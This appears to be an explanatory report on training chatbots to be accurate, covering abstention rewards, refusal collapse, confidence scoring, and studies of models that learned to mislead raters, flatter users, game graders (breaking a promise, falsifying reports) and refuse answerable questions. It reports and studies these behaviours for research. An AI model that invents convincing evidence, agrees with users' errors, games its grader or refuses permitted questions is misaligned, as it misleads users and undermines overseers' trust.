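| Training | Without documents: correct / wrong / declined | With documents: correct / wrong / declined |
| --- | --- | --- |
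| None | 40.1 / 44.5 / 15.4 | 48.8 / 43.5 / 7.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.9 / 71.1 / 0 | 50.7 / 49.3 / 0 |
| +1 for correct, −1 for anything else | 42.8 / 57.2 / 0 | 60.3 / 39.5 / 0.2 |
| TruthRL | 38.7 / 16.3 / 45.0 | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 |

This is direct evidence for the grading argument. The model almost stopped abstaining when abstaining scored the same as an error, and its wrong answers fell by more than half when abstaining scored better. Without documents, its correct answers fell by only 1.4 points while its wrong answers fell by 28, so it must have been fairly good at identifying which questions it would get wrong.

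Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining on the questions with documents. At −0.5, which sets the threshold at 25%, Llama declined to answer 15.4% of questions and got 26.9% wrong. At +0.5, which sets it at 75%, Llama declined 33.7% and got 15.8% wrong. Both rates moved in the direction the threshold rule predicts. Wei's team concluded that a reward of 0 worked best, but their main score also gave 0 for abstaining. If it had given half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would have scored 51.6 and the model trained with 0 would have scored 49.2.

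Reinforcement learning also taught the model to decline questions more selectively than supervised training did. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a model to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong in all 256 attempts. That model declined 91% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, although it had solved 83% of them before fine-tuning. The TruthRL model declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

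TruthRL did worse on MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts. Both models scored slightly below zero there, with and without documents, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher.

### Full credit for abstaining

A developer can also give "I don't know" the same reward as a correct answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* with a method called Binary RAR. A language model compares each answer with web documents. The answer earns 0 if any part of it contradicts them and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it always earns 1.

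By the threshold rule, a model should then answer only if it is certain, but the KL penalty prevents this. On the Alder Street question, "March 12" and "I don't know" earn the same reward, so their optimal probabilities keep their starting ratio of three to one. With a weak penalty, "March 21" almost disappears, and the model gives the correct date with probability 0.75 and says "I don't know" with probability 0.25. On the Mill Lane question, it would almost always abstain. In both cases, training removes the false answers and otherwise keeps what the model already tended to do.

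Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B this way and tested it on PopQA, a set of questions about both well-known and obscure entities. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and the model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions. Correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers told the model to guess anyway, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had become more cautious without losing knowledge. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

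The method depends on a starting model that already says "I don't know" sometimes, and on a suitable KL penalty. In one test with the penalty's weight, β, at 0.001, the model learned to write very short answers, which rarely contradict anything but are less useful. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The checker gives full marks to a false statement that none of the documents contradict, such as a wrong date for a bridge they don't mention.

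### KARL and models that stop answering

TruthRL's rewards don't always work so well. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used them to train the same two models on Natural Questions and found that both quickly became too cautious. In the worst case, with 64 questions in each training batch, Llama soon declined every question. Every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so training had no further effect.

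The researchers traced this to groups that contained wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers. These were the most common of the groups that affect abstention, and in each one "I don't know" is the best answer available. The model therefore learned to abstain before it learned to recall more facts.

Under KARL, if at least one answer in the group is correct, wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1, but if none is correct, abstaining earns +1. To prevent early collapse, the first stage of training uses an ordinary 1-or-0 reward for half the questions, and the second stage uses KARL's rewards for all questions. The table gives results on Natural Questions.

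| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: correct / wrong / declined | Qwen 2.5 7B: correct / wrong / declined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| 1 for correct, 0 otherwise | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0 |
| TruthRL's rewards | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

Gao and colleagues rank KARL first on a measure that also penalises declining too often. When a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, KARL scores higher than TruthRL's rewards for Llama (26.0 to 23.4) but lower for Qwen (2.1 to 6.8). When a wrong answer loses three points, KARL scores lower for both models. KARL is better for a developer who wants more answers and can tolerate more mistakes.

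This preference for answering arises because KARL penalises abstaining whenever a group of attempts contains a correct answer. Even if a model is right only one time in ten, a group of eight attempts will contain a correct answer 57% of the time.

The first stage can't use the 1-or-0 reward for every question. When the researchers tried this, the model stopped saying "I don't know" altogether. It didn't start again in the second stage, because training can only reward an abstention if the model writes one.

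### How a model can learn to refuse everything

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain such collapses mathematically. Their analysis, from August 2026, treats each reply as a choice between answering and abstaining. Let a be the probability that the model answers and q the chance that its answer is right. With a penalty of λ, the average reward is a × ((1 + λ)q − λ), and the push on the logit for answering is

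a(1 − a) × ((1 + λ)q − λ)

One simulation has two kinds of question. The model is right 90% of the time on the easy half and 20% of the time on the hard half. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%. Answering earns an average of +0.45 on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one. The best policy is therefore to answer only the easy questions, which earns an average of about 0.23 over all questions. Answering everything earns −1.48, and refusing everything earns 0.

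If the model had a separate logit for each question, training would find roughly the best policy. But a real model uses the same parameters for all questions, so training that makes it less likely to answer hard questions can also make it less likely to answer easy ones. The losses on the hard half are much larger than the gains on the easy half, so training pushes the model towards refusing overall. This looks like progress because the average reward rises.

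As the model answers less often, it learns more slowly. The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers half the questions, about 0.01 when it answers one in a hundred and about 0.0001 when it answers one in ten thousand. At that last rate, the model almost never answers an easy question, so it almost never gets the reward that would teach it to answer more of them. Che and colleagues proved that, under their conditions, the average reward approaches zero roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time. The model may eventually recover, but this can take an extremely long time.

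Developers might expect the KL penalty to prevent this. Its push on the same logit, however, is

−β × a(1 − a) × (current logit − starting logit)

This contains the same factor of a(1 − a), so the pull back towards answering fades along with the reward's push. Suppose β is 0.001 and the model, which started by answering 88% of questions, now answers one in ten thousand. Its logit has fallen by about 11, so the pull back is 0.011 × a(1 − a). The combined push towards refusing is about 1.48 × a(1 − a), roughly 130 times stronger.

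The total KL penalty is also limited. A model that refuses everything has a KL of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, so the penalty subtracts 0.002 points per question. Answering as it did at the start loses the model about 1.3 points. A KL penalty with the two versions of the model swapped would stop the collapse, because it grows without limit as the chance of answering approaches zero, but developers don't normally use it.

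### Group normalisation and the 50% threshold

GRPO introduces another problem by dividing rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose a model that rarely answers writes a group of 16 replies, with one answer and 15 abstentions. The answer's advantage is +3.9 if it is correct and −3.9 if it is wrong. Whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, 4.5 or 9 makes no difference, because a larger penalty raises the standard deviation by the same proportion. For a group of G replies with one answer, the advantage is ±√(G − 1).

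Normalisation therefore removes the effect of the penalty's size, and training behaves as if the penalty were 1. Under a penalty of 4.5, an answer with a 70% chance of being right should lose 0.65 points on average. After normalisation, its average advantage is 3.9 × (0.7 − 0.3), or about +1.5, so training encourages the model to give it. Training now favours answering when the chance of being right is above 50%, rather than above 82%.

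This happens only while answers are rare. Once several appear in each group, the original penalty has some effect again, so on questions between the two thresholds the model settles at about one answer per group. How often it abstains on these questions therefore depends on the group size, which the developer probably chose for other reasons. Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation avoids the shift in threshold but not the collapse. Discarding groups in which every reply earned the same reward and generating new ones does not help either, because each update has more effect but the average effect per reply stays the same.

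### Tests of the collapse on language models

Che's team tested the theory by training Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions for which answering everything would lose points. They tracked 500 easy questions that weren't in the training set. Within ten updates, the median probability that the model would answer one fell from nearly 1 to below 0.01, and it stayed near zero for 8,000 updates. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. All three runs showed the same pattern.

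A control experiment removed the rewards for the hard questions and changed nothing else. The model then kept answering the easy ones, which confirms that the losses on hard questions had made it stop answering. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters stopped answering just as quickly, and it took about 6,000 updates to begin answering most of the easy questions again.

### Scoring a stated confidence

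Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Once a checker has marked the answer, the report earns a score based on the Brier rule, which statisticians devised for weather forecasts:

score = 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. When the model gives a date for the Alder Street bridge, it is right one time in three. The table compares three levels of confidence.

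| Reported confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

The honest report earns the most whatever the chance of being right. But the Brier rule alone doesn't reward knowledge, since the model could answer "February 30" with a confidence of 0 and score a perfect 1. The remedy adds a reward for being correct, which must be worth more than 1 point to guarantee that greater accuracy always raises the average score. With a reward of 2, "February 30" still earns 1, the honest report on the present mixture of dates earns an average of 1.44, and the correct date with full confidence earns 3.

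The developer applies the threshold only after training. With a penalty of 3, the chatbot would withhold any answer with confidence below 75% and tell the user "I don't know". The developer can change the threshold without retraining the model. Training doesn't collapse in the same way, because the model answers every question during training and so keeps receiving information about all of them.

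In tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method raised the share of easy questions the chatbot would answer from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. With the larger model, the chatbot would have answered 98% of the easy questions.

The method still needs accurate labels. With the error-prone raters described above, the model would score highest by predicting whether the raters would approve an answer, so it would report 58% confidence in dates that are right only 33% of the time.

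The tests also leave out much of what a commercial chatbot does. Both models came from the Qwen 2.5 family, the larger one had only one run, and all the questions had short answers. In the collapse experiments, the model chose between answering and refusing with its first token, so these experiments don't show what would happen if it could refuse in its own words. In the tests of the remedy, a separate linear formula calculated the model's confidence from its internal state. Che and colleagues didn't test confidence that the model writes out, and they cite evidence that such statements reflect how committed the model is to an answer more than whether the answer is correct.

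### Why TruthRL didn't collapse

Che and colleagues see no conflict between their theory and TruthRL's success. TruthRL used a penalty of 1, which group normalisation leaves unchanged. Collapse also requires that answering every question loses points on average, which retrieved documents can prevent. With them, the untrained Llama model scored +5.3 on CRAG.

This explanation is incomplete. Without documents, the untrained models scored −4.4 (Llama) and −17.4 (Qwen) on CRAG, yet after training they still answered 55% and 34% of the questions. The theory assumes that the model has limited ability to treat questions differently, and these models could probably separate familiar questions from unfamiliar ones before the general push towards refusing took over. Gao's team used the same rewards and the same two models on questions where the untrained models scored −16.6 and −21.5, and the results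 ranged from excessive caution to total refusal. A developer who uses these rewards should therefore monitor how often the model answers questions it is known to get right, because the average reward can keep rising while the model collapses into refusal.

### A separate model that decides which answers to show

A second model, the selector, can also decide whether to abstain. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with reinforcement learning on Qwen3 14B. For the selector approach, they left the chatbot unchanged and used 8,000 of its answers as training data, each marked right or wrong by comparison with reference answers. The selector is much like a reward model, but it scores answers when users ask questions instead of during training. The system shows an answer only if the selector rates its chance of being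 right above the threshold.

The baseline was the original model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, adjusted to match its accuracy on 500 other questions. On TriviaQA, with results combined for thresholds of 65% and 85%, the model answered 30.9% of questions with the selector and 20.2% with the baseline. The share of answers that were wrong was 14.5% with the selector and 23.0% with the baseline. None of the changes the team tested to reinforcement learning gave a consistent improvement, but each run used only 504 questions, so this is weak evidence against the approach.

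The selector worked less well on a different set of questions, NQ-Open. It did better than the model's own estimate, but it lost more points for wrong answers than it gained for correct ones, so a system that never answered would have scored higher. Terven and colleagues had trained the selector and adjusted its estimates using only TriviaQA questions. A developer who builds a selector from raters' labels would need to check its estimates again on each new kind of question.

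## Detecting when training raises approval but not accuracy

Training a chatbot on raters' judgements can raise the share of answers that raters approve without raising the share that are true. This is most likely when the chatbot can't find the right answer but can make a wrong one more convincing. The same training can improve accuracy when the chatbot can find the right answer and raters tend to recognise it. Approval figures look the same in both cases, so a developer has to check separately whether the answers are true.

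### How training favours convincing mistakes

Suppose raters approve wrong answers 50% of the time when the chatbot states them assertively and 20% of the time when it hedges. They approve correct answers 95% of the time in either style. The chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong, stating half of those wrong answers assertively and hedging on the rest.

On the questions the model gets wrong, the average reward is 0.35. The policy gradient is 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.35), or +0.075, for the assertive style and −0.075 for the hedged one. If the model never produces the right answers to these questions, training keeps favoring the assertive style until nearly all its mistakes are assertive.

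| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True answers | 700 | 700 |
| True answers approved | 665 | 665 |
| False answers approved | 105 | 150 |
| Share of all answers approved | 77% | 81.5% |
| Share of approved answers that are false | 13.6% | 18.4% |

This can happen even if the model has no information about the raters. It states some mistakes assertively and hedges others, and the assertive ones get more reward, so training makes them more common. A KL penalty limits the shift, but perhaps only slightly. With β at 0.1 and a reward gap of 0.3, the ratio of assertive to hedged mistakes grows by a factor of e^(0.3/0.1), or about 20, so the assertive share rises from 50% to 95%.

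The raters also approve a larger share of false answers after training, 50% rather than 35%, although they apply the same standards throughout. A developer who measured their error rate only before training would be relying on an outdated figure by the end.

Now suppose the model can find the right answer to a question. It gives the correct answer with probability 0.3, an assertive wrong one with probability 0.3 and a hedged wrong one with probability 0.4. The average reward is 0.515, and the pushes are +0.131, −0.005 and −0.126 respectively. Training with the same flawed raters now makes both kinds of mistake less likely, so the chatbot becomes more accurate. With β at 0.1, the correct answer would end up with a probability of about 99%.

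The 50% and 20% are invented, but the direction is realistic. Crowdworkers in Hosking's study missed more errors in assertive texts, and reward models also tend to score hedged answers lower.

### The 2024 experiment on misled raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes real people approve of a model's answers more often without making those answers more accurate. They used two tasks and trained models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards.

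In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, raters had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork for the reading task and 10 students with Python experience for the programming task. Raters earned more money for correct judgements.

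Automatic scorers supplied the rewards during training. For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, which resembled the simple tests that raters wrote.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
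| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three set-ups. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong answers became more convincing. With the specialised reward model, raters did worse than chance on the reading task.

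The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. In one case, a rater cited its made-up statistics as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. On one problem, its faulty program passed only 26.8% of the full test suite. The untrained model's faulty program passed 58.3%, but its error was easier to see.

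Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious flaws in the training code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to a few hundred. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they could score only how plausible an argument sounded. When Chandna's team reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter for about 98% of questions.

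They then gave both the model and the scorer the full passage, switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the text. Wen's team told them that limited information was a deliberate, realistic feature of the design, but the paper doesn't mention this.

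Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with human raters. The programming results may be more reliable, although the code also cut short about a third of the programming problems. The original experiment therefore shows that training can produce mistakes that fool careful people, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary training does so. Both sets of results fit the calculation above, since the model could only become more persuasive when the passage was missing but learned to answer correctly when it was available.

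### Preference for agreement

A chatbot can also win approval through sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong. If a user says that the Alder Street bridge opened on March 21, a sycophantic chatbot will confirm the date even if it would have said March 12 had the user not suggested one.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause of sycophancy in human preferences. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal.

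No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can greatly amplify a small preference. If agreeing with the user raised that chance from 50% to 56%, a Bradley–Terry reward model would score agreement 0.24 higher. With β at 0.1, a chatbot that agreed half the time before training would agree about 92% of the time afterwards. But if truthfulness had the same weight as agreement, a false answer that agreed with the user would score the same as a true one that didn't, and training would favour neither.

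Experiments with the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 also gave mixed results. As Sharma's team selected more strongly for answers the model scored highly, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Users could easily sway the chatbots of the time. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user doubted its answer, and a user's tentative wrong suggestion lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%.

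### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how these pressures affected a commercial product. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the chatbot used memories of earlier conversations and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This explanation was made after the event and didn't come from a controlled experiment, so it doesn't establish how much the new reward contributed.

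OpenAI's tests before release had the same weakness as the training, because a chatbot trained partly to please users will tend to do well in a trial that measures whether users are pleased. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the new version because of the users' reactions. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block releases over such concerns even when user trials look good.

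### When sycophancy appears in training

More recent measurements suggest that preference training is often not the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. In one test, they asked the models mathematical and medical questions and then disputed the answers. The table shows how often each model changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

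| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference training made two of the three models less likely to give up a correct answer. Two further tests covered agreement with opinions and emotional validation. Across the three tests and three model families, preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These are small models, and much of their fine-tuning data came from larger chatbots that had already been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy may have come indirectly from human preferences. In all three families, the preferred answers in the training data also showed more signs of sycophancy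 than the rejected ones, as expected from Sharma's findings.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and distinguished two behaviours that a single score can combine. When a prompt included someone's claim about the answer, every pretrained model already shifted towards that answer, and shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. When a user objected after the model had answered, pretrained models mostly kept their answers, but every version with later training gave them up more often. If the objection named another answer, most of the versions with later training abandoned answers they had strongly favoured about as readily as ones they had barely favoured.

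This seems to conflict with the high rates Yang's team found in pretrained models, but the tests differed. Yang's team used objections that escalated to include reasons and citations, while Yao's simplest objection gave no reason. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the benchmark Yang's team used, notes that such benchmarks fix the content of the objection and whether it names an answer, and don't test how much those choices matter. Sycophancy rates from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare.

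Users may still penalise a chatbot that resists them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, or gave it no such instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, the objective version was 81.9% accurate, compared with 59.6% for the version without instructions and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version.

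About 400 people then used one of the four versions to discuss policy or improve their emails. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, but didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. The participants were discussing opinions and drafts, not checking facts, so their ratings don't show that people prefer false answers.

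Sycophancy also varies by subject. Anthropic's classifier found it in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, according to a 2026 report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Few of those conversations would have had a reference answer for checking Claude's replies.

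### Models that side with the grader

In the examples so far, a model can drift towards whatever earns approval without knowing who is judging it. A more capable model might instead work out what its grader wants and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader is right, a model trying to please the grader behaves the same as one trying to do the task properly.

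The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether a model followed the grader's preferences or those of OpenAI's leadership by changing what it was taught about each. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader rewarded one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Any difference in how the copies then behaved showed whose preferences the model followed.

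They applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that had included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it couldn't finish its programming task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these rates of breaking the promise:

| Version of the model | Believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed that the grader rewarded honesty |
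| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read the documents, so believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it much more honest, while believing the opposite had little effect. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. In 14 programming tests, the model also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on harmless matters such as quotation marks. Its response to conflicts between other authorities changed much less.

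None of the tests asked factual questions, and the documents described an automatic code grader, not human raters. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested. The results therefore don't show that a chatbot trained on correct/incorrect marks will state falsehoods it expects raters to believe.

They do show why that possibility needs testing. Suppose a model has learned that the Alder Street bridge opened on March 12, and also that raters rely on the page that misprints the date as March 21. A reward-seeking model would answer "March 21". Teaching it more facts wouldn't correct the answer, because it has already learned the right date, and a test marked from the same page would count the answer as correct. The same method could examine this directly, using one set of documents that describes raters who accept a popular misconception and another that describes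 raters who reject it. In a LessWrong discussion of the work, one of the researchers agreed that the method could probably measure sycophancy, but said that they had done little to explore other uses.

### Checks during training

The most useful check is to save versions of the chatbot throughout training and compare raters' approval with independently verified accuracy. An invented training run shows what to look for:

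| Updates | Answers approved | Answers that are true | False answers approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 77% | 70% | 35% |
| 200 | 81% | 75% | 40% |
| 400 | 83% | 76% | 47% |
| 600 | 86% | 70% | 66% |

A developer who looked only at approval would release the last version, even though it is no more accurate than the first and its mistakes are much harder to catch. The version after 200 updates is probably the best choice. The next version scored one point higher on accuracy, but the margin of error is about 4 points with 1,000 questions per version, and raters approve more of the next version's mistakes.

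The last column is often the clearest warning sign. In the earlier example with assertive and hedged mistakes, training raised overall approval by 4.5 points but approval of false answers by 15. With 1,000 answers from each version, the margins of error on those changes would be about 3.5 and 8 points. The comparison is fairest on questions that both versions got wrong, as in Wen's experiment. Otherwise, approval of false answers could rise just because training had corrected the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones.

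The people who verify accuracy need better evidence than the raters had, such as the town's records instead of a web search, and enough time to use it. They shouldn't know which version of the chatbot wrote an answer or whether raters approved it. Many of the answers they check should be approved ones, because those contain the mistakes that convinced the raters. If the false answers they find share a feature, such as invented statistics, the developer can look for that feature in the rest of the training data.

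Sycophancy should be tested separately, because a chatbot can answer plain questions well and still go along with a user's mistakes. The developer can ask when a bridge opened, ask again with a wrong guess in the prompt, such as "I think it was March 21", and then object after a correct answer. The test should use several wordings of each prompt. It should also include cases where the user is right and the chatbot is wrong, because otherwise a chatbot that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

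Examining a model's internal activity has been less reliable so far. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses this method and almost perfectly identifies faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than chance on their own trained model.

Stopping training early helps only if accuracy rose before it began to fall. In Chandna's rerun of the original reading experiment, the reward rose while accuracy fell from about 52% to about 50%, so no stopping point would have produced a better model, and the developer would have had to change the reward.

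### Better rewards and confessions

The most direct remedy is to give the scorer enough information to recognise the truth. This accounts for much of the improvement to 72% in Chandna's experiment. Wen's team also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and the remaining mistakes misled raters far less often.

An easier change is to alter the input to an existing reward model. Sharma's team added a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers, then used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best of several candidate answers. The selected answers were more truthful than those selected without the added dialogue. Instructions to the chatbot can also help, as Naveed and Fain's objective version showed, but a developer who then judged the result by user satisfaction might remove them.

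OpenAI has also tested a separate reward for admitting faults. In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the model first answers as usual. After a further prompt, it writes a confession that lists what the answer should have achieved, says whether it succeeded and notes any doubts. A second reward model scores the confession only for honesty. The confession does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

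The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, including hallucination. On average, it broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage is out of all cases, including those where it followed its instructions, so if it had misbehaved half the time, it would have left about 9% of its failures unconfessed.

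A confession scorer can make mistakes, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is still the easiest way to satisfy it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of getting a high score by cheating, so cheating earns more reward on average. Lying in the confession might also work 50% of the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and if the scorer accepts that evidence more than 50% of the time, confessing earns more reward on average than lying.

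In one experiment that supports this, a weak judge that was bad at counting scored both answers and confessions on tasks that specified the number of words in each sentence. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge increasingly accepted its wrong answers. Over the same period, the model's confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its failures.

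Confessions are better at revealing some factual errors than others. Most of the failures they missed occurred when the model was confused or didn't realise that it had made a mistake. If a model invents a date for the Mill Lane bridge, it may have some internal sign that it is guessing, which it could report. It would have no such sign if it had learned "March 21" from a misprint. OpenAI also describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept that reveals bad behaviour without preventing it.

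A developer could still use confessions to decide which approved answers to verify first. Lowering an answer's reward because of its confession would be riskier, since the model would then earn more reward by not confessing.

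## Measuring whether the answers became more accurate

A developer can test whether training made a chatbot more accurate by asking it the same factual questions before and after training and checking each answer against a reliable source. The developer should count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, because training often changes all three. A chatbot that guesses can give more correct answers than one that abstains more often, while also giving five times as many wrong ones.

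### Held-out questions

The test questions have to cover facts that weren't in the training set, not just reword the training questions. For example, if raters marked answers about the date the Alder Street bridge opened, a question about the month it opened tests the same fact. Each question also needs a document that establishes the correct answer, preferably a better one than the raters used.

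The testing company Artificial Analysis prepared 6,000 such questions for *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An AI system wrote them from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including law, health and software, then revised or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several right answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The grading has a fourth category, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8.

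Published questions can end up in a model's training text. Artificial Analysis (2025) published 600 of its questions and kept the rest private, which allows a check for this. When the company released a revised test in October 2026, 86 models scored on average only 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so there was little sign that models in general had memorised the public ones.

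Asking both versions of a chatbot the same questions also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 1,000 answers, training corrects 80 wrong ones and makes 50 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rises by 3 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 points. If each version had answered a different set of 1,000 questions, the margin would be about 4 points, and the rise could easily be due to chance.

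### Accuracy, errors and abstentions

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. Model A always gives an answer, while model B declines 40 times.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 60 | 52 |
| Wrong | 40 | 8 |
| Abstained | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy (correct answers out of all questions) | 60% | 52% |
| Wrong answers out of those attempted | 40% | 13% |
| Score with +1 for correct, −1 for wrong, 0 for abstaining | 20 | 44 |

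Accuracy is a useful measure for a user who will check every answer, such as a librarian who wants a likely date to look up. The error rate among attempted answers matters more to someone who will act on an answer without checking it and can ask elsewhere if the chatbot declines. But a model could get an error rate of zero by correctly answering one easy question out of 100 and declining the rest, so evaluations should also report the number of attempts.

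The combined score suits a developer who can estimate how much harm a mistake does. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses λ points, A scores 60 − 40λ and B scores 52 − 8λ. The scores are equal when λ is 0.25, because A gives 8 more correct answers than B but also 32 more wrong ones. B is therefore better if a wrong answer does more than a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good.

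Kalai and colleagues give a real example with two OpenAI models from 2025. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model's accuracy is two points higher, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Its combined score is −51, and the newer model's is −4.

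AA-Omniscience uses the same combined score, with instructions to answer only if confident. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original 2025 results. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + abstained)

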